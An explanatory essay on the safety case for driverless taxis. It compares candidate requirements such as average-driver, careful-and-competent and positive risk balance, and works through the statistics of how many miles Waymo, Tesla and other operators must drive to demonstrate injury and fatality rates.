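# Judging whether driverless taxis are safe enough to run: requirements, evidence and commercial pressure

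## What a driverless taxi is and what has to be shown about it

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers, who order it through an app, with nobody on board to drive or supervise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller ones there, and Chinese operators include Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. California has had more of this activity than any other state. A 2012 law opened its roads to tests with a human driver, and passenger service began in 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

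### How the car drives

The car uses sensors to detect the road around it. Companies disagree about which sensors it needs. Waymo relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and on detailed maps made in advance, while Tesla uses cameras and much lighter maps, which makes its cars cheaper to build (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, reported for a Chinese business daily). Software then identifies nearby objects, estimates where they are going, plans a path and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. It repeats these steps many times a second.

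An automated driving system (ADS) consists of hardware and software. *Express Terms*, a draft of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines an ADS as a system that performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

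Every ADS on the road today is designed to drive only in certain areas and on certain road types, within limits on speed, weather and hours. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. They can be narrower than a passenger would guess from the service map. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that until November 2026, by the company's own count, Waymo's cars used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. Any claim that a robotaxi is safe therefore applies only to a particular set of roads and conditions.

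The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the important distinction for a taxi is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 system, however capable it looks, is driver assistance. It steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and step in when it errs. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operating conditions and handles any problems itself, with no person standing by to take the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) classifies Waymo's system as Level 4, with no human driver in the car or at a remote desk. A good safety record at Level 2 depends on both the software and the person supervising it, so it is hard to know how safe the software would be without supervision.

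The fallback replaces the supervisor. When a component fails, or the car is about to leave its operating conditions, the ADS must bring the car to what the California draft calls a minimal risk condition, in practice a stable stop. A fallback is useful only if it still works after something else has broken. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a center divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly paper, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position. The ADS shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds.

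### The people who keep it running

A driverless taxi still depends on staff. When its software cannot resolve a scene, such as a blocked lane with an officer waving traffic around, it can send a request to a remote assistance center. An agent there looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a way through. California's draft separates this from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant may give the car information, advice or a new goal, while the ADS keeps driving. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, described the same division in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, saying that the ADS alone works out how to carry out a suggestion safely.

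Transmission delay is a practical reason to have remote staff advise a driverless car rather than drive it. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, and the agent's reply adds further delay. Of the seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in February 2026, only Tesla said its remote staff can drive the car directly, according to Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*, a blog post on Wired's reporting. Waymo's exception is its US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

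Waymo told the senator that about 70 agents, roughly half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, so the cars must drive without help most of the time. But none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help.

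*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, based on Waymo's filings with the state utilities commission. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one about every 200 miles. A request for advice can be a sensible precaution, so a stop is not necessarily a failure, but a car that needs a person's help every 200 miles is not yet driving entirely by itself.

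Other staff charge, clean, repair and retrieve the cars. Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo brought in an outside firm, Moove, to oversee maintenance in Phoenix. Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, told 刘's newspaper that ground crews, remote staff, charging, insurance and parking make up a large share of a robotaxi's running costs. Ground crews also matter to passengers, because a car that cannot restart blocks its lane until someone comes for it.

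### From safety driver to paying passenger

Companies usually introduce a driverless service in steps. They begin with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over. They then remove the safety driver and run the cars empty or with employees aboard. After that they admit the public, often from a waiting list, and charge fares. California's permits follow the same order. The California State Assembly paper reports that 36 companies may test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without one, and three have received a permit to deploy without a human driver.

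A company repeats these steps for each new city, vehicle or type of road. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it had begun driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It also said that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon run without a specialist, at first for employees only. According to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo opened commercial service in three of those four cities on September 1, after an employee-only stage of less than eight weeks.

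That need not mean Waymo rushed, since it had already tested in those cities with specialists aboard and had years of driverless operation elsewhere. But eight weeks of driving in Tampa cannot show much about rare events there, so the case for opening has to rely on experience from Phoenix or San Francisco and on an argument that the experience carries over. The case for a new vehicle has to rely on experience with earlier vehicles in the same way. Waymo built up its service on modified Jaguars and by August 2026 had about 300 of a new van, the Ojai, in commercial use with its sixth-generation system, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

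Tesla mixed the stages. It started a trial service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began offering the public rides without them in January 2026. As late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) said only that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Whatever the company calls it, a service like this is a supervised test with passengers until the monitors leave the cars.

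### Reliability, safety and validation

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. They come apart easily.

Reliability is how rarely the system fails to drive as required, per mile and under stated conditions. A car that stopped whenever its software was in doubt would rarely hit anything, but passengers couldn't count on it to get them anywhere on time. Something close to this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software to handle dark signals better. California now requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in a live traffic lane that ends only when a person retrieves or drives the car. Stopping can also be dangerous, and the reports must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle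 or came to rest on rail tracks.

A driverless taxi is safe if the risk of death or injury is acceptably low. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A fleet could complete nearly every trip without a problem and still be unsafe if its rare failures were like this one.

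Validation means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough in the real conditions it will meet. Without it, a system might be safe, but nobody would know. Waymo's freeway service shows how hard this is. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle) up to June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. But that benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison is little help in judging freeway driving.

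A Waymo spokesperson said the company's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the public could ride there in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. A year later the DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways after, among other incidents, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. A count of crashes would therefore have missed this fault, which years of testing had not removed.

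Waymo judges whether a system is ready to launch by using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It uses crash statistics afterwards as a check. A new service has no crash record on the day it opens, so the decision to launch has to be based on some argument of this kind.

### Who runs these services in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, Hong (2026) reported in October in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It then had roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The cars are spread very unevenly, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger cited in September.

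In February Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. Hubbard's figures put California alone at about 357,000 a week by September, so the national total must now be well above the February number. He also found that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles that quarter had no rider aboard. Rider-only miles include these empty miles, so they are a poor measure of how many people the service has carried, though a fair measure of its exposure to traffic.

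Tesla's driverless operation is much smaller than Waymo's, though growing fast. In early June, 刘 counted only about 20 cars running unsupervised, all in Austin, where Elon Musk had planned to have 500 by the end of 2025. Musk had said that further expansion was waiting for a better version of the software. Tesla then reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and more than a million by September 3 (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If both figures were current when announced, the cars were covering about 14,000 miles a day in between. Twenty cars would each have had to drive 700 miles a day, so the fleet had presumably grown over the summer. Waymo was driving about 360,000 miles a day in California alone.

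Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas using a vehicle of its own design, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted. Outside the United States, the main operators are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go is the best known, and Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) described WeRide and Pony.ai as serious competitors to Waymo that are speeding up their own expansion abroad. But detailed public evidence on safety comes overwhelmingly from Waymo's American cities, and a finding about Waymo in Phoenix does not transfer to Apollo Go in Wuhan or Tesla in Austin.

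The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, Hong reported, and Waymo has raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion this year to expand. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, promised more than a million paid US rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026). The company also reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times the October fleet. This much money can pay for a lot of testing, but it also creates an expectation of growth by a certain date, and evidence about rare failures may not be available by then. What evidence should a company have to produce before it carries the public without a driver, and does business pressure lead companies to launch before they have it?

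## Setting the requirement: how safe is safe enough

Before anyone can judge the evidence for a driverless taxi, they have to decide what that evidence must show. "Safer than a human driver" is an incomplete requirement because it doesn't specify which human, how much safer, or safer for whom. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on safety principles, describes the responses to a consultation on this question by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on anything more specific.

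### The candidate requirements

The lowest of the usual bars is *safer than the average human driver*. A fleet passes if, on comparable roads, it has fewer crashes or injuries per mile than all human drivers taken together, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The average also depends on the cars people drive. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares a new automated car with a typical 12-year-old car that lacks automatic emergency braking. The new car could beat the average because of its automatic braking, even if its driving software made it more dangerous than the same car with a person at the wheel, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy.

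*As safe as a sober, attentive driver* is a stricter requirement. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, so a company has to estimate their crash rate or, as Waymo does, simulate their reactions. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* recalls that a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica this year. The company cited a model in which a human driver would have hit the child harder. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, called that response tone-deaf. His technical objection, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, is that the model covers only what a driver does once the danger is visible, when a careful person might already have slowed down because there was a school.

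Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In June 2026 the government proposed to set the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, in a consultation that closed on September 9, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government considers this higher than the average driver's standard, since the average includes people who can drive well but don't always do so. Its draft describes the standard through ten principles, most of them about behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

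The government considered but rejected adding a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results and that British collision data are unreliable in some police areas. Collision counts are also available only after a vehicle has been authorized. These are good reasons not to base a launch decision on crash rates alone. But without any number, two officials could watch the same car and disagree about whether it was competent.

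*Positive risk balance* means less harm overall with the system than without it. Koopman and Widen trace the term to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made a reduction in harm a condition for licensing automated cars. People usually calculate it per mile, which makes it look the same as the average-driver test. The two differ when the system adds driving, as Waymo's empty miles do. Hubbard put the empty share in California at nearly 48%. At that share, a fleet whose rides all replaced trips of the same length in passengers' own cars would drive about 1.9 miles for each mile it replaced, so it would have to cause about 48% less harm per mile to keep total harm the same. The required reduction is much smaller if the rides replace Uber trips, because Ubers also run empty between fares.

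American regulators use *absence of unreasonable risk* as their standard. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people face it, how useful the product is and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, applies this standard to one defect at a time, through recalls. It treats a steering wheel that comes off as an unreasonable risk, but generally not a car that crashes more than other cars for no identifiable reason. Koopman imagines a fleet that drives as well as the average 18-year-old. It might have no defect to recall, but a city full of such cars would be more dangerous than it is now.

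### What human drivers achieve

Most of these requirements need a human rate for comparison. The figures below come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), except the vehicle count, which comes from NHTSA estimates published by the National Safety Council, a safety nonprofit. The crash and vehicle rates are the counts divided by the 3,294 billion miles that Americans drove in 2024.

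| United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million miles |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million miles |
| Crashes with injuries | 1.68 million | 51 | 2 million miles |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 530,000 miles |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 10.9 million | 332 | 300,000 miles |

The last two rows differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. A robotaxi company's record includes every crash involving any of its cars, so the fair human figure is the rate at which vehicles are involved in crashes, about one every 300,000 miles. Using the crash count instead would make human drivers look 43% safer than they are.

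The death rate is also falling. NHTSA put it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), and at 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate for the first half of 2025 was also below the full-year rate, at 1.05, so 1.02 probably understates the rate for all of 2026 a little. Even so, a benchmark fixed in 2024 is already too easy to meet.

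Injury estimates vary by source. The National Safety Council estimates that 4.9 million injuries in 2024 led to a medical consultation, twice NHTSA's figure.

The choice of roads can matter more than any of this. NHTSA (2026) reports that rural roads carried 31% of the miles in 2024 but had 41% of the deaths. That works out at roughly 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles on rural roads and 1.0 on urban ones, so the national rate is an easier benchmark for a city taxi service than the urban rate. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate on the most dangerous class of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike. They also report that Britain had one death per 192 million miles, against one per 74 million in the United States at about the same time, so a car exactly as safe as the average American driver would be more than twice as deadly as the average British driver.

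The rate also depends on which drivers are counted, though the size of that effect is harder to estimate. In 2024, 30% of deaths were in crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit. Leaving out those deaths lowers the rate from 1.19 to about 0.83, but that overcorrects, because drunk drivers will still hit some robotaxis. Leaving out only the drunk drivers removes 20% of the drivers in fatal crashes. Speeding was involved in 29% of deaths and distraction in 8%, but these categories overlap with alcohol, so the percentages can't simply be added.

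### The case against relying on an average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. He accepts that a fleet should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but he calls this "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement, and criticizes companies for treating it as the only one.

Koopman asks the reader to imagine that every car in America becomes autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. His point, which is hard to dispute, is that saving 30,000 lives a year would not settle whether the cars were acceptable.

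The example combines two wrongs, because the harm has moved onto children and the cars are driving recklessly. Koopman and Widen quote a milder case from the researcher Noah Goodall that isolates the shift in harm, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall says only that this "may not be acceptable", and reasonable people will disagree. One objection is that passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, while the pedestrians never agreed to the risk. A European Commission ethics report of 2020 took the strict view that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Under the looser British draft, vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group.

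The planning software could cause a shift like this. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that recent planning methods minimize risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective, which need not reduce the risk to each of the other people on the road. The safest maneuver for the car may be worse for the cyclist beside it. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* raises the same worry, that the cars will protect their passengers more than anyone else.

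So far there is little sign of it in Waymo's injury figures. The UK government cites the company's claim that, over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Those figures cover one operator in American cities.

Koopman's second requirement is that robotaxis show no pattern of dangerous driving that the company could reasonably have fixed, such as running red lights or driving into floodwater, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Such patterns may not show up in injury rates at all. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, a quarter of the reports in Austin's public incident database from July 2023 to June 2026 involved robotaxis that blocked traffic or ignored police directions.

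Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that the law should treat a company the same way it treats a human driver. Courts don't excuse a driver who kills someone by running a red light, even if that driver has saved a thousand lives. Koopman and Widen also think companies should count crashes in their safety record even when somebody else was mostly to blame. A fleet that brakes for no visible reason might have twice the usual number of rear-end collisions without being legally at fault in any of them.

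Koopman proposes a set of thresholds, all of which a service must pass, so that a very good score on one can't make up for failing another. They include overall harm, harm to each group, defensive driving and obedience to road rules. Once a service has passed them all, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Critics of a stricter requirement argue that it holds machines to a standard nobody applies to people. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 people a year. He wants "progress, not perfection", measured over millions of miles rather than by one viral video. The British government argues that requiring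 more than careful and competent driving would delay deployment, and so delay saving lives.

Human driving has become safer on average while some groups have fared worse. NHTSA estimates that total road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025 while cyclist deaths rose by 4%, and nobody concluded that the year's progress was unacceptable. The share of US road deaths among people outside vehicles, including motorcyclists, rose from 20% in 1996 to 38% in 2024, but few people would give up airbags because of that.

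That comparison helps less than it seems to, because Koopman is concerned about a product that makes things worse for someone. An airbag protects the driver without making the car any more likely to hit a cyclist. Society also judges drivers only partly by outcomes. People get a license by showing an examiner how they drive, and they can lose it for driving drunk even if they hit nothing.

The reply is still right that if a fleet really does halve injuries, keeping it off the road because it fails one threshold means that people get hurt who otherwise wouldn't. How many depends on how long the failure takes to fix. Waiting a few weeks for engineers to correct a software fault would lead to few extra injuries. There would be far more if the fleet had to wait until it met a group threshold that it might miss for years, and the argument over whether to wait is about cases like that.

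The group rule also has a practical weakness, because the number of possible groups has no natural limit. If a regulator checked 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked worse off by luck alone, so the regulator has to name the groups before looking at the data.

### A worked example

Suppose human drivers on certain streets cause 100 injuries over a given distance, 10 of them to cyclists. A robotaxi fleet drives the same distance on the same streets and causes 50 injuries, 20 of them to cyclists. Injuries to cyclists have doubled, while injuries to everyone else have fallen from 90 to 30.

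| Requirement | Does the fleet pass? |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Yes, with half the injuries |
| As safe as a sober, attentive driver | Probably in total, unless such drivers would have caused fewer than 50; almost certainly not for cyclists |
| Careful and competent (Britain) | Doubtful: roads are safer overall, but the draft principles on vulnerable road users and on risk to each group count against it |
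| Positive risk balance | Yes, if the fleet's miles replaced human miles |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on the cause |
| No added risk to any group | No |

The British result is only "doubtful" because ministers must "have particular regard" to the principles, which leaves them room to weigh one against another. Under the American standard, the result would depend on why the cyclists were hurt. If the cars kept turning across bike lanes without yielding, that is a defect and NHTSA could seek a recall. If the extra injuries had no common cause, the fleet could pass.

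Twenty injuries against a human benchmark of 10 are much stronger evidence of a real difference when the benchmark is well established. If the 10 is a rate based on years of records, chance alone would produce 20 or more injuries about once in 300 trials. If the 10 is itself a single count over the same miles, the probability is closer to one in 20.

The two sides disagree about what to do next. Banning the fleet and going back to human drivers would prevent injuries to 10 cyclists but injure 60 other people. Someone who looks only at totals would keep the fleet running. Koopman would ask for a fleet that caused, say, 60 injuries with eight to cyclists, and would prefer it to the current one even though more people would get hurt. In practice, the sensible course is to find out why cyclists are being hit and meanwhile keep the cars off the streets where it happens most. That would preserve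 most of the benefit if the injuries cluster on certain streets.

### What the public expects

Survey evidence suggests that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average human driver. Koopman and Widen report a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu in which respondents found the cars tolerable at four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only at about 100 times as safe.

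Measured by deaths per mile, driverless taxis four to five times as safe as US driving in 2024 would average one death every 340 to 420 million miles. Taxis a hundred times as safe would average one every 8.4 billion miles, about 30 times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. No company could show today that it meets the hundredfold standard, and survey respondents who choose a round number are probably not thinking about how to check it.

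British evidence points to a less demanding standard. An earlier government proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed, though people who answer consultations aren't a cross-section of the public. More recently, the Department for Transport ran six workshops in three places and found moderate support for the standard, which grew when participants understood that it meant driving better than the average driver. Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behavior and seldom mentioned statistics, and one suggested using the advanced driving test. A report by DG Cities found that safety wasn't a priority for many respondents, but that promising more than careful and competent driving could raise support significantly.

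These findings don't yield a single multiple that would satisfy everyone. They do support Koopman's point that most people don't think of good driving in terms of crash rates, so a requirement written only in those terms is unlikely to reassure them.

### A requirement that could be used

A workable requirement must specify the outcome, the rate allowed, the conditions that apply, the level of confidence required and the behaviors that are never acceptable. For a taxi service in one city, it might read as follows.

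This requirement applies on the city's surface streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any hour, in dry weather or ordinary rain. Per mile, the fleet's vehicles must be in injury crashes no more than half as often as human-driven vehicles on the same streets, counting every such crash regardless of blame. The operator must show this with 95% confidence, using a human benchmark no more than two years old. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and occupants of other vehicles must each suffer no more injuries per mile from the fleet than from human drivers. If any group's injuries exceed that rate by more than chance would produce one time in 20, the operator must restrict service until it has found and corrected the cause. The vehicles must not run red lights, drive against traffic, pass stopped school buses, enter closed roads or disobey police and fire crews. After any confirmed case, the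 operator must suspend driving in those circumstances until it has shown that its correction works. The operator must make its case again for each new vehicle model, new area or major software change.

Setting the limit at half the overall rate is a judgment. At least one of alcohol, speeding and distraction is involved in between 30% and 67% of US road deaths, depending on how much they overlap, so half the overall rate roughly approximates the rate for sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers. Based on national figures, the limit would be about 47 vehicles in injury crashes per 100 million miles, but a city should use its own figures.

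The operator must prove that total injuries are low, but injuries to a particular group, such as cyclists, trigger action only once they are clearly high. The group threshold is more lenient because a new fleet may go a long time without injuring enough cyclists to prove anything either way. As a result, a modest added risk to cyclists could go unnoticed for a while. The rule on forbidden behaviors partly makes up for this, because a single recorded red-light violation is enough to prevent the operator from carrying on as before.

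A requirement based on deaths would be closer to what people care about most, but deaths are so rare that a fleet could run for years before its record was useful evidence. Even injury crashes take millions of miles to accumulate, so a new service cannot meet the second condition when it opens. The regulator can keep the fleet small until the service does meet it.

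## How many miles it takes to demonstrate reliability

The rarer a failure is, the further a fleet has to drive to show that it is rare. Suppose failures happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. So a fleet that drives 3/r miles without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below r. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, the fleet must drive about three million miles without one.

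The 95% means that a fleet with a failure rate of r or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe enough.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule gives a distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. At the time, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

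Waymo could now cover the distance in under a year and a half. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles to the end of March, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of about 50 million miles in three months. But it could drive that far only because it was already running a public taxi service. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could demonstrate safety before launch, and for deaths it still cannot.

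### When there have been deaths

Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to demonstrate reliability. After one death, it must have driven so far that human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of covering the same distance with no more than one death. If r is the human death rate per mile, that takes 4.74/r miles, compared with 3/r when there are no deaths. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's figure for r.

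| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would have deaths fairly often, so it would need to drive much further to show that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock estimate the distance as n = s × (1.645 / (h − s))², where s is the fleet's true death rate and h is the human rate. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 5 billion miles.

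Even after 5 billion miles, that fleet would have only a 50% chance of passing, because bad luck could easily push its count too high. An 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the hundred cars. A fleet only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

Whether a company can ever prove its case on deaths depends heavily on how much safer its cars are, because larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would need about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing, while a fleet a fifth as deadly would need about 580 million. These figures use exact Poisson probabilities, which suit small counts better than the formula above.

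Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic because they treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark can change during the years a fleet spends gathering evidence.

### Why injuries can be tested sooner

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distances needed to demonstrate reliability are about 70 times shorter. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless vehicles match the human injury rate. Showing a 20% improvement on that rate, with an 80% chance of passing the test, would take 161 million miles.

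The next table applies the 3/r rule to the human benchmarks Waymo uses for its cities. These benchmarks are higher than national averages because they cover busy city streets, and the one for all injuries is also adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. The last row uses the urban death rate of about 1.0 per 100 million miles, derived earlier from NHTSA's figures for 2024.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Number expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles |
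|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 1,020 |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | about 440 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 58 |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | 2.7 |

Airbag deployments are also a useful measure because airbags go off when an impact is hard enough, whether or not anyone is in the robotaxi. The count therefore doesn't depend on how many passengers the fleet carries or on whether people report minor injuries.

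Waymo's record is now long enough to settle the first three rows, and its reductions there are far larger than chance could explain.

### What Waymo's record can show about deaths

Waymo drove its 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Two recorded fatal crashes happened during that period. NBC Bay Area described one, a collision in San Francisco in January 2025, as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact sent the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

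A third death doesn't belong in the calculation. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026) adds in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down before the contact. The crash happened after June, and Waymo's mileage total excludes Dallas, so counting the death without the Dallas miles would overstate the fleet's death rate.

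Waymo's two deaths in 271.3 million miles are a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a quarter below the urban human rate. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer 49% of the time, so the difference is almost no evidence that Waymo is safer. The data show with 95% confidence only that Waymo's death rate is below 2.3 per 100 million miles, which rules out three times the human rate but not twice.

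The comparison remains inconclusive with a higher human benchmark. The human figure should count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, so it is probably somewhat above 1.0. At a rate of 1.5, human drivers would average about four fatal crashes over the same distance, and the chance of two or fewer would still be 23%.

A motorcyclist who runs into the back of a car can fairly be blamed for the crash, but if such crashes don't count against Waymo, the human benchmark must also leave out blameless drivers, which would lower it. Even if Waymo had no deaths to count, its miles would only be enough to show a rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and it would need at least 300 million miles to show a rate below 1.0. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

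With no further deaths, Waymo could show a death rate below 1.0 after about 630 million miles. The remaining 360 million would take about seven quarters at its spring 2026 pace, and less if the fleet keeps growing. One more death would raise the total needed to 775 million miles.

Deaths may have fallen by much less than the 95% that Waymo reports for serious injuries and deaths combined, so that figure doesn't remove the need to wait for more data on deaths. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. By Waymo's definition, those three should include both fatal crashes, whereas with human drivers only about one in 15 or 20 such crashes would be fatal. Three crashes are very few, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Good software can prevent most of the crashes a car would cause, but it can do much less about a vehicle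 that hits the car at speed.

Other operators are much further from demonstrating reliability. Tesla had driven about a million unsupervised miles by September. Even if there were no deaths in that distance, it would support only the claim that the death rate is below 300 per 100 million miles. If there were no injury crashes either, Tesla could just about show that its cars' injury-crash rate is no higher than that of Austin drivers, which Waymo puts at 3.25 per million miles.

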